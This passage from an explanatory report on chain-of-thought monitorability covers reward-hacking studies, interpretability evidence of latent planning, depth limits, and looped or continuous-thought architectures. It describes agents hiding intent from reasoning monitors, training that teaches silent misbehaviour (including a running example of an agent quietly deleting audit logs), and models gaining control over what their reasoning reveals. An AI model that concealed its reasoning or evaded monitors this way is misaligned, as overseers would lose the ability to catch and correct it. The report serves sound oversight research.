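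Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found the opposite in their 2025 research on reward hacking. A monitor was far more effective when it could read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI gives the example of a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code. A reviewer could easily miss the bug, but would find it quickly if the agent had written that it intended to cheat. In that case the agent's reasoning stated its intent openly. An agent that has convinced itself that its action is permitted won't write such statements, and its reasoning may reassure a monitor that would otherwise have been suspicious.

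An operator could guard against this by running the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once with the reasoning included, and acting on a flag from either run. On the AISI records, this combination would have missed at most 19% of the violations, because it would miss only those that both runs missed. It would also produce at least as many false alarms as whichever run produced more.

### What training does to the text

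OpenAI warns that penalising an agent during training for writing about cheating may not stop the cheating. Baker and colleagues found that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning can continue to misbehave while no longer showing signs of it in that reasoning.

To see why, suppose the agent in the server example earns 1 point for the quick deletion and 0.8 for the slower route through the cache, but loses 0.5 if a monitor finds that its reasoning mentions destroying records.

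| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Deletes the logs and mentions the lost records | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Clears the cache and old build files | 0.8 |
| Deletes the logs without mentioning the records | 1.0 |

The penalty makes the honest deletion the worst option, but the silent deletion still earns the most. Training could push the agent towards either of the other two options, depending on which it tries and how often. If it learns to delete silently, the developer will see fewer alarming sentences and may conclude that the agent has improved. Penalising the deletion itself would avoid this problem if the developer could detect deletions without relying on the reasoning.

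Even when developers don't grade the reasoning, the tasks they reward can affect it. Young reports that in the Anthropic study, rewarding models for correct answers made their reasoning somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. In another experiment in the study, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints but disclosed them in fewer than 2% of cases, and according to Exame, they often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer.

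In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied a more ordinary form of training, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and code. They rewarded only correct answers and the required format. They trained two small models (1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters) and measured monitorability mainly with hint tests scored by g-mean². The table shows the average change for both models on several kinds of test question.

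| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types combined | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All types except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early, though the first column may overstate it because it records the best score a model reached in the first 300 steps. The choice of training data mattered a great deal, and training the larger model only on science made it clearly less monitorable on code. Adding a final stage of instruction-following practice raised that model's peak score from 0.54 to 0.64. Monitorability did not reliably rise with ability.

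Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt. They did not find that the answers depended more on the written reasoning. A model that pays closer attention to its prompt may mention a hint more often, which helps a monitor looking for hints, but it won't necessarily write down more of what it expects its actions to cause.

Xiong and colleagues also found lower monitorability on harder questions. This need not contradict METR's finding, because they measured the difficulty of the questions, while METR made the clues harder to work out. A model can still use an easy hint to a very hard question without writing about it. Similarly, an agent doing a complicated clean-up job on the server might not write about an obvious consequence.

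These findings are compatible with Baker and colleagues' because the two studies used different rewards. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, the model gained nothing by hiding its reasoning, whereas penalizing bad thoughts directly rewards hiding them. But neither study shows how a large commercial model's reasoning changes over full training, in which developers combine many kinds of reward.

A model may also be told to leave something out of its reasoning. Researchers call the ability to do this CoT controllability. In March 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought under such instructions. This fits Duzan and Cooper Stickland's tests, in which models revealed their instructions to conceal. Low controllability offers some protection against deliberate concealment, but none against an influence the model wouldn't have mentioned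 anyway.

Outsiders have little information about how training has affected the reasoning of the most capable models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers compare faithfulness scores from before and after post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into a working assistant. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some faithfulness results but use different tests, and Google DeepMind doesn't report such results systematically in its safety framework reports. No leading developer publishes the full set of tests the paper recommends.

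## Evidence that networks plan inside their activations

An agent can keep a plan out of its written reasoning only if its network can work the plan out in its activations. Researchers can rarely tell from behaviour alone whether a network does this, because an agent that avoids a trap may have foreseen it or may have learned a rule of thumb that gives the same answer. By looking inside networks, they have found fairly strong evidence of planning in small ones that play games. In language models, the best evidence is of models choosing a word shortly before writing it, which is much simpler than foreseeing what a command will do to a server.

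### Three grades of evidence

The evidence comes in three grades, each harder to obtain than the one before:

1. Decoding: researchers can read a future outcome from the activations before the network acts.
2. Causal use: changing that representation changes the output in the way the supposed plan implies.
3. Comparison: the network represents several possible futures and chooses between them.

In the earlier server example, decoding would mean finding a representation of the loss of the audit records in the agent's activations before it issued the command. To show causal use, researchers would have to change that representation and see the agent choose differently. Comparison would require the network to represent both the deletion and the cache route and choose between them by comparing their outcomes, as the planning loop in the first section does.

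The usual tool for decoding is a probe. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

score(k) = w(k) · h + b(k)

where h is the activation vector and the probe learns the weights w(k) and the offset b(k). If the probe does well on new examples, the vector contains information about the answer. The network may not use that information, and there may be no plan behind it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, but the model needs no plan to count.

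A probe can also predict the right answer from clues unrelated to planning. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave the language model Gemma-4-31B small maps with two routes and used a probe to look for traces of the route it did not choose. At first, the probe had to identify the end of that route. But in all 300 pilot maps, the end had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by finding the smallest number. Sion then changed the target to a point midway along the route. The probe got both maps in a matched pair right only 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a simple method that used features of the text and the model's choice. A more sensitive probe might have found the other route, so Sion does not conclude that the model ignored it.

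Researchers test causal use by intervening. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs that differ in one important detail, copy an activation from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If the output changes, that activation carried information the network was using. In steering, they add a vector instead:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction associated with some concept, such as a particular rhyme, and α sets the strength of the push.

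### A chess network that looks ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through many lines of play. They switched off the search, leaving a 15-layer transformer that takes in a position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass. The transformer handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a token, so the researchers could inspect each square's activations separately.

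The experiments used about 22,500 puzzles, chosen from 900,000 because this network solved them and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network that plans this sequence should hold important information in its activations for h4 before the knight moves.

Patching supported this. The researchers made a small change to each position that altered the best move, then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, doing this at the square of White's second move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the square of the first move and the altered square, the most influential other square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

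Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head (one of several parallel attention units in a layer) that often carried information from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. Setting just one of this head's attention values to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the move the player would make after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles itself.

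This is good evidence that the network uses a representation of a future move. It is weaker evidence of a full rollout, because the square of the opponent's reply was not similarly important, and the researchers are unsure why. They also followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares it with others. They chose unusually hard puzzles because look-ahead was likely to matter in them.

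Chess may also be a favourable case because of how the network learned. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a later study of the same network, training pushed its move probabilities to match how often an explicit search had visited each move. The network was learning to reproduce a planner's results. Ordinary text gives a language model no such systematic training signal.

### Plans that researchers could draw on the board

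The closest thing to a readable internal rollout comes from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in a small grid. A careless push can leave a box permanently stuck, so an agent has to consider later consequences. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent without a separate world model. The agent's network has three layers and runs through them three times before each action.

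The researchers trained probes to predict from which direction, if at all, the agent will next step onto each square, and in which direction it will next push a box off it. Each probe had just 160 parameters and used only the activations for one square at a time. These probes far outperformed probes trained on the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They show future actions and their effects on the boxes, but not a sequence of complete board positions.

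The arrows also changed as the network computed. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one or assigned a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the decoded plan came to predict the agent's later actions better.

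Bush and colleagues then steered the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and it normally took the short one. They added the vector for "never steps here" to squares on the short path, and a vector for the right direction to the first square of the long path. Depending on the layer, the agent solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% with random vectors. A similar intervention on a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% with random vectors. In the examples they show, the decoded plan also switched to the longer route.

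These experiments show that the agent's internal plans affect what it does. It is less certain that the agent compares plans, because the evidence that it evaluates them consists mostly of examples. A network might repair a blocked route square by square without ever comparing two complete plans. Even so, abandoning a route because it leads nowhere is much closer to the planning loop than anything researchers have shown in a language model.

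The method required a lot of prior knowledge. The researchers guessed which concepts the agent would plan with, and they could label every square of the 8-by-8 grid by watching how each game ended. An agent on a server has no such grid, and nobody has a complete list of the consequences it might represent.

### Choosing a word in advance

Rhyme is a convenient test of planning in language models because the first line of a couplet restricts a word the model will write several words later. The best-known result comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Hanna and Ameisen describe it, the model followed a line about a carrot, ending in "grab it", with one ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found an internal representation of "rabbit" before the model wrote the word. Changing that representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

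Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a suitable lead-up. Suppose a model has the text "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". That representation may well cause it to write "Austin" later, but it would have written "is" next even without that representation, so this example meets only the first condition.

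Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models continued sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" if the word after it will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", the more common article. The 4-billion model did better, the 8-billion model did better still, and the 14-billion model was right on more than 80% of the sentences that needed "an". In another task, the models continued "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Models below 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

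The researchers looked for a plan using transcoders, extra networks that break a layer's activity into many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each stands for one concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that made "an" more likely. Switching off the "accountant" features made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying their activity by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, including in the 4-billion and 8-billion models. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because the model produces "a" by default.

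A feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by holding all the other features fixed, and the effect became much weaker. Most of the influence therefore passed through intermediate features, as we would expect if the model works back from the noun to the article, though this would be planning only one word ahead.

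Longer plans were much harder to find. When the same models completed rhyming couplets, the largest produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the 14-billion-parameter model switch to a new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which shows forward planning. But the words in between did not make the new rhyme more likely, since the steered model reached it as often from the original wording as from the wording it had written under steering. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models did prepare for a whole phrase, such as "in the night".

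Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to reward planning, because the model is given the correct next word even after it makes a mistake. Reinforcement learning might reward planning more, because the model has to continue from its own output. Today's agents go through a lot of reinforcement learning, so results from small models on couplets may understate how well agents can plan.

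### Information that a model holds but does not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where in the text a model stores its planned rhyme, and whether it uses what it stores there. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, and focused on the last word of the first line and the line break after it. The line break is a natural place to store a rhyme chosen before the second line begins.

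Probes at the line break detected information about the coming rhyme, and the signal grew stronger with model size in all three families. On ordinary text, probes for the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The models thus seemed to hold information about a distant word mainly when the task required it.

The patching results were quite different. Suppose the first line ends in "fright", and the researchers replace the activations in every layer at one position with those from a version ending in "fear". The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the substituted word.

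| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on information stored at the line break. At around layer 30, control over the rhyme passed from the line's last word to the line break, and Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to just five attention heads. The other models apparently drew on the last word directly when producing the rhyme. This is a serious problem for a monitor that relies on decoding alone, because a probe at the line break would have suggested a plan in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B that those models did not use.

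The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is too large to be explained by the small sample. The experiment also measured only the final rhyme, so it does not show whether Gemma-3-27B adjusted the earlier words to lead up to that rhyme, as backward planning requires.

A failed intervention can also wrongly suggest that a model has no plan. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) tried to redirect rhymes in the older Gemma 2 2B with six standard methods, including probes, steering and patching, and all six failed. Steering did work on a factual question, where it got the model to answer "Berlin" instead of "Paris" with 39% probability. But only a method that separated the activations into sparse features, as transcoders do, could redirect the rhymes. Ma and Rui's negative results are harder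 to dismiss in this way, because they replaced all the activations at the line break, and the same method worked well at the last word.

### How many steps a model can plan without writing

A rollout requires a model to take several steps that depend on each other, whereas for a rhyme it only has to represent one future word. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many such steps models could learn to take in a single forward pass.

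Their task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a starting point. The model receives the connections in random order, together with the start and the end of one branch, and must name the first point on that branch. For example, with three branches of three points each, it might receive:

> 9–2, 7–1, start–3, 1–5, 8–6, start–4, 4–9, start–7, 3–8. Target: 5.

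Point 5 connects to 1, 1 connects to 7, and 7 connects to the start, so the answer is 7. All the branches look alike near the start, so the model has to trace the whole branch to do better than guessing. Lengthening the branches adds steps to the plan.

Since guessing is easier with fewer branches, the researchers rescaled accuracy for a graph with k branches:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

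A skill of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect performance. A model counted as able to plan at a given depth if its skill was clearly above chance for at least one number of branches. Training gave credit only for the correct final answer, and all the graphs in a given training run had the same depth.

| Model and condition | Greatest depth |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 steps |
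| Qwen 2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B, fine-tuned | 4 steps |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, without examples | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with solved examples in the prompt | 7 steps |
| Best models trained on five steps, tested on longer graphs | 8 steps |
| Models trained to write out each step | 20 steps, the most tested |

The small transformer had 1.6 million parameters, so a very large increase in size added only a few steps. Larger models did much better with more branches, but they could not handle much longer ones. Models usually failed abruptly. A fine-tuned model could be almost perfect at one depth and no better than chance at the next. GPT-5.4 declined more gradually. Given solved examples, it had a skill of 0.36 at six steps and ten branches, which means it was right about 42% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

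Models trained on six-step graphs learned nothing useful, but some models trained on five-step graphs could solve six-step ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is discovering the strategy, since models that have it can apply it to slightly longer problems. In the small transformer, attention ran backward from the target along the correct branch, which suggests that the strategy was to trace the path in reverse.

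The researchers find this reassuring for chain-of-thought monitoring, because models that cannot discover long plans in their activations will have to write them out. The measurements support the serial-depth argument from an earlier section, though the measured limit is much tighter than the number of layers alone would suggest.

How far ahead a transformer can plan in one pass depends on how it learns. Xu and colleagues cite work by Saparov and colleagues (2025) in which small transformers planned at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of easy and hard graphs. In theory, a transformer can do better. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes one with k layers that can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, or 33 steps for eight layers. It also proves that ordinary training can find this solution, given suitable worked examples. The eight-layer transformer in *The Depth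 Ceiling* learned to plan only three steps ahead on its own.

Real training data mixes easy and hard problems, so the single-depth experiments probably make discovery harder than it is in practice. GPT-5.4 had been through ordinary large-scale training and still stopped at seven steps, which partly weakens this objection. However, that result comes from 100 test graphs per setting, and the researchers could not fine-tune the model. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so later tests of frontier models without written reasoning are a better guide to the current limit.

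The graphs are also deliberately free of shortcuts, whereas an agent trained on thousands of disk clean-ups doesn't have to work out each consequence of emptying a cache in turn.

### From a rhyme to a consequence

The studies differ as much in the kind of future they examined as in the strength of their evidence.

| Study | The future in question | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | The player's own later move in chess | Causal use |
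| Bush and colleagues | The agent's path and the movement of boxes | Causal use, with examples that suggest comparison |
| Lindsey and colleagues | The last word of the next line | Causal use, including the lead-up |
| Hanna and Ameisen | The next noun, or a rhyme | Causal use, with a lead-up of only a word or a short phrase |
| Ma and Rui | A rhyme | Causal use at the line break in one model, decoding in some others |
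| Xu and colleagues | The route to a point on a graph | Correct answers that require several steps |

Xu and colleagues inferred planning mainly from success on a task that seems impossible without it, so their work does not fit neatly into the three grades. Their results show how far a model can plan but reveal much less about what it represents while planning.

Comparison is the grade with the least support in language models. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It compressed activations into a small set of codes and measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. The activations held information about correct continuations that the model did not write. This suggests that a model can keep alternatives available, but the method finds statistical patterns across many prompts, so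 it does not show that a model weighed the alternatives before choosing. The rhyme experiments also show that a model may never use information it holds.

Planning a rhyme also differs from predicting an action's consequences, because a model that represents "rabbit" can make the prediction true by writing the word. Whether deleting a directory destroys the only copy of the audit records depends on the server, so an agent that foresees the loss must know something about how the server works and apply it to this command. Sokoban is a closer case, since the agent represents what its pushes will do to the boxes, but the rules are fixed and the whole board is visible. None of these experiments shows a language model silently predicting what an action will do to its surroundings and choosing the action because of that prediction.

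These results also don't rule out that an agent could foresee the loss of the audit records inside its activations. *The Depth Ceiling* is evidence against latent planning of schemes that take dozens of dependent steps, but foreseeing that loss may take only one or two steps, and even the smallest transformer in the study managed three.

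## How architecture and training move planning out of the text

How far a network can plan in a single pass depends on how many steps its layers allow and how well training has taught it to use them. Some new designs let a network run through more steps before it writes the next token, and better training can teach it to plan further with the steps it already has. Either way, the agent can reach the same plan with fewer written words, which leaves a monitor with less to read.

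### Feeding back vectors instead of words

An ordinary language model ends each forward pass with a vector, h(t), and uses it to pick one token. The next pass starts from that token's embedding, which is the vector the network always uses to represent it. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues removed this bottleneck. Their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), skips the choice of token and feeds the vector straight back in:

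ordinary reasoning: input(t+1) = embedding of the token chosen from h(t)

continuous thought: input(t+1) = h(t)

Markers in the text switch the model between this mode and writing. To train the model, Hao and colleagues started with problems that had written step-by-step solutions. They replaced the first step with continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on. At each stage, they scored the model only on the remaining text.

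Each written token in an earlier example carried at most about 18 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 65,536 bits. No network can use all of that room reliably, but a vector can still hold much more than a word can, including several options at once. Hao and colleagues interrupted a model that reasoned in vectors partway through a logic puzzle and made it write its next step. It spread its probability over several possible steps, which they interpret as a search that keeps several routes open and drops the poor ones later. The model was small and trained specifically for such puzzles. On this task it beat a version that reasoned in writing, but it did worse than that version on school mathematics.

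This design would leave a monitor with almost nothing to read. On the server from the earlier sections, an agent could compare the log deletion with the cache route over a dozen continuous thoughts, and the transcript would show nothing between the task and the command. In a network with L layers, k continuous thoughts allow

(k + 1) × L serial steps

before the next readable token. The opaque serial depth therefore grows with every thought, without a fixed limit.

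Continuous thoughts are slow to train because the model has to finish one pass before it can start the next. With text, a transformer normally learns from every position at once, since all the words are already there. The blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that developers also still use text because models learn to reason in writing partly from human examples. There are no such examples of reasoning in vectors.

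### Looping the layers

Recurrent depth keeps the written tokens and lengthens the computation between them. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe a network with three parts. The first part, P, turns the text x into vectors e. The core, R, revises a state s over and over, and the last part, C, turns the final state into probabilities for the next token:

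e = P(x)

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1 to r

next-token probabilities = C(s(r))

The state starts as random numbers, and R receives e again in every round. The network stores only eight layers: two in P, four in R and two in C. With 32 rounds, the data pass through 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers before a token appears. Training varied the number of rounds, so an operator can run more rounds for a harder problem.

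In general:

serial steps before a token ≈ layers outside the loop + r × layers inside it

A network that runs all 100 of its layers four times performs about 400 serial steps before it outputs any text. The table compares designs with 100 stored layers, using a plan of 2,000 steps in which each step depends on the one before.

| Design | Serial steps between readable tokens | Fewest tokens written before the final pass |
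|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 | 19 |
| Middle 40 layers run four times | 220 | 9 |
| All 100 layers run four times | 400 | 4 |
| Continuous thoughts | no fixed limit | 0 |

Astral Codex Ten argues that looping a network's layers is no worse than adding layers, because safety depends on the total depth between tokens. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and few people objected to the increase. On this view, a network that stores 100 layers and runs them four times is as hard to monitor as one that stores 400.

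Looping is attractive because, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, a network with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory. But looping only reuses what the layers have already learned and doesn't add room for more knowledge, as new layers would. Each loop also takes computing time. With a budget of 100,000 layer computations, a 100-layer network can write 1,000 tokens, but only 250 if it is looped four times. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between more computation per token and more tokens, and only the extra tokens give a monitor more to read.

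### What changes over a model's training

Developers can also reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning while leaving the architecture unchanged. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (10 November 2026) examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect CoT controllability, introduced in an earlier section, and no-CoT capability. No-CoT capability is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any intermediate reasoning. Inc. Russia reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI released in September.

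Better pretraining and some architectural changes raised no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could raise controllability.

The study measures pretraining by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens))

A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, which falls to 4 if the probability rises to 1/4. Models with lower perplexity probably do more silent reasoning, because people often write down results without the working. To predict the total in "the three invoices came to £14,730", a model has to add up the invoices before it writes the number, and pretraining rewards it for doing so in a single pass.

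draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the link is strong and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures. A correlation of this kind can't show how much of the gain comes from better prediction itself, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to have more layers. For a monitor the distinction hardly matters. Reducing perplexity is what pretraining is for, so if the link holds, ordinary progress will make written reasoning less necessary even if nobody introduces a loop.

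The finding about reinforcement learning is more surprising, because OpenAI's research in March 2026 had found that controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its reasoning, was low and fell with more reinforcement learning. Korbak, Carroll and Baker described the test as an early warning and judged that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time. Six months later, the system card for Astra, OpenAI's published report on the model's abilities and risks, showed a steep rise. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%.

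Both findings may be correct, because "reinforcement learning" covers many kinds of task. Training on mathematics does little to reward a model for managing its own reasoning, while training on long jobs with tools and other agents may teach it to keep track of what it writes and for whom. Model-generated data could have a similar effect if it includes text about how models reason or how companies monitor them. These explanations are guesses, and testing them would require training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of tasks and data.

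OpenAI calls no-CoT capability and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but the model may still write it out. In Dhoot's tests, described earlier, models that could decode a hint silently usually reasoned about it openly. Controllability measures how well a model follows instructions about its reasoning, but most deployed agents receive no instruction to hide anything. According to Inc. Russia, in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor.

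The proxies can also miss problems. A model could score low on both and still not mention the casual remark that made it prefer deleting the logs, as the experiments on unstated influences showed. OpenAI nevertheless concludes from the two trends that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes a cause that neither proxy captures. He explains that the company's rule against grading the chain of thought is becoming harder to keep because agents now mix reasoning with tool calls and messages to people and other agents. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary between graded and ungraded text. An agent that learns from graded messages never to mention destroying records may carry that habit into its private reasoning.

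### Silent reasoning measured in human time

Evaluators need a common scale for problems as different as arithmetic and logic puzzles, and one option is the time a skilled person would take. They give the model problems of known length, make it answer without writing any reasoning, and fit a curve to its successes. A simple version is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a problem, β sets how steeply success falls, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. With h = 30 minutes and β = 1, the model would solve 80% of problems that take a person seven and a half minutes and 20% of those that take two hours.

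AISI estimated a no-CoT time horizon of about 30 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, using only mathematics tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* separately tested a wider set of tasks and put the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task, leaving few failures to help locate the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

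Even the lower end of that range was ahead of the same researchers' earlier forecast, which used data from 2019 to April 2026. Their median forecast was that silent reasoning horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Understanding AI cites another comparison, in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 solves a task half the time, Astra would solve it about 90% of the time.

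AISI's figure is uncertain. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI warned that the estimate may be inflated because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also had little time for the work and could not complete its tests of how easily monitors could follow Astra when it acted as an agent. A problem that takes a person half an hour may require far fewer dependent steps from a model than from the person if the model remembers a similar problem or does much of the work in parallel.

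The types of task on which Astra improved matter more for foresight than the headline number. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports much higher scores on tasks that need serial reasoning. These include following a chain of entries that each point to the next, reasoning about causes, and predicting what someone with a false belief will do. An agent needs all of these skills to predict the effects of a command. In the earlier example, a weaker model might have had to write down how the three files together pointed to trouble with a regulator, but a model with Astra's scores probably would not.

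AISI had expected some of this. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts from companies, governments, charities and universities in *Loss of Oversight*. They examined what overseers can learn from a model's behaviour, chain of thought, internal activations and memory, and from training that encourages honesty. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode without intervention.

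AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2 December 2026) that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. They define an agent as monitorable to the extent that it can be caught doing something undesirable. By this standard, an agent that reasons silently may still be easy to monitor if its actions show that it is misbehaving. The log deletion would not show this, because the command looks routine.

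OpenAI's results, which thezvi reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suggest that its newest models are getting better at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought, but that monitors which also see the actions can still catch the attempts tested so far.

### The dispute over Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. Kahn (2026) writes in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that the method covers part of the network. This is a much smaller change than replacing the chain of thought with continuous vectors, and Astra still writes a chain of thought.

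OpenAI disputed the report but did not deny using some looping. According to Kahn, its researchers said the article was unduly alarming, since the company had limited its use of the looped design to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki said, as quoted in an earlier section, that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and he promised to share more about the architecture later. Outsiders can't tell from this ratio how many layers Astra has or how often any of them run, and they can't check the ratio without also knowing GPT-4's layer count.

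In its system card for Astra, OpenAI describes a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, The Stack reports. OpenAI also says that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors, but nobody intended this.

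The cause of the drop in Astra's monitorability remains in dispute. Pachocki expected monitoring to become more difficult for reasons that do not depend on architecture. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence rather than to the architecture or to training pressure on the chain of thought. According to Understanding AI, looping probably contributed. OpenAI's November study lists some architectural changes among the things that improve reasoning without a chain of thought, but that doesn't show how much of Astra's improvement they explain. The cleanest test would compare two versions of the same model, trained the same way, one with the loop and one without.

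Pachocki may be right about the depth, but monitoring could still have become much harder. Doubling a network's depth at most halves the tokens that a strictly serial plan requires, which makes the plan harder to monitor, but only to a limited degree. The bigger uncertainty is how much of the available depth a model uses. *The Depth Ceiling*, discussed in the previous section, reports that GPT-5.4 managed about seven planning steps in one pass, while Astral Codex Ten puts modern frontier models at around 100 layers. Even if each planning step takes several layers, there is probably room for a model of the same depth to learn to plan much further without writing out its steps.

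Critics worried about the precedent as well as the model. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI appeared to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines if the report was true. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the step potentially reckless. He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI was investing heavily in reading them in real time. Other experts told Kahn that modest looping might do little harm in Astra, but that competitors would copy the technique and extend it until the reasoning was completely opaque.

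This argument about precedent is stronger than the claim that Astra already thinks in secret. The same method that gives two rounds can give 32, and at each step a company can point out that the new model is only slightly deeper than the last. A factor of two looks small next to GPT-4, but if each new generation doubled the depth again, four generations would multiply it by 16.

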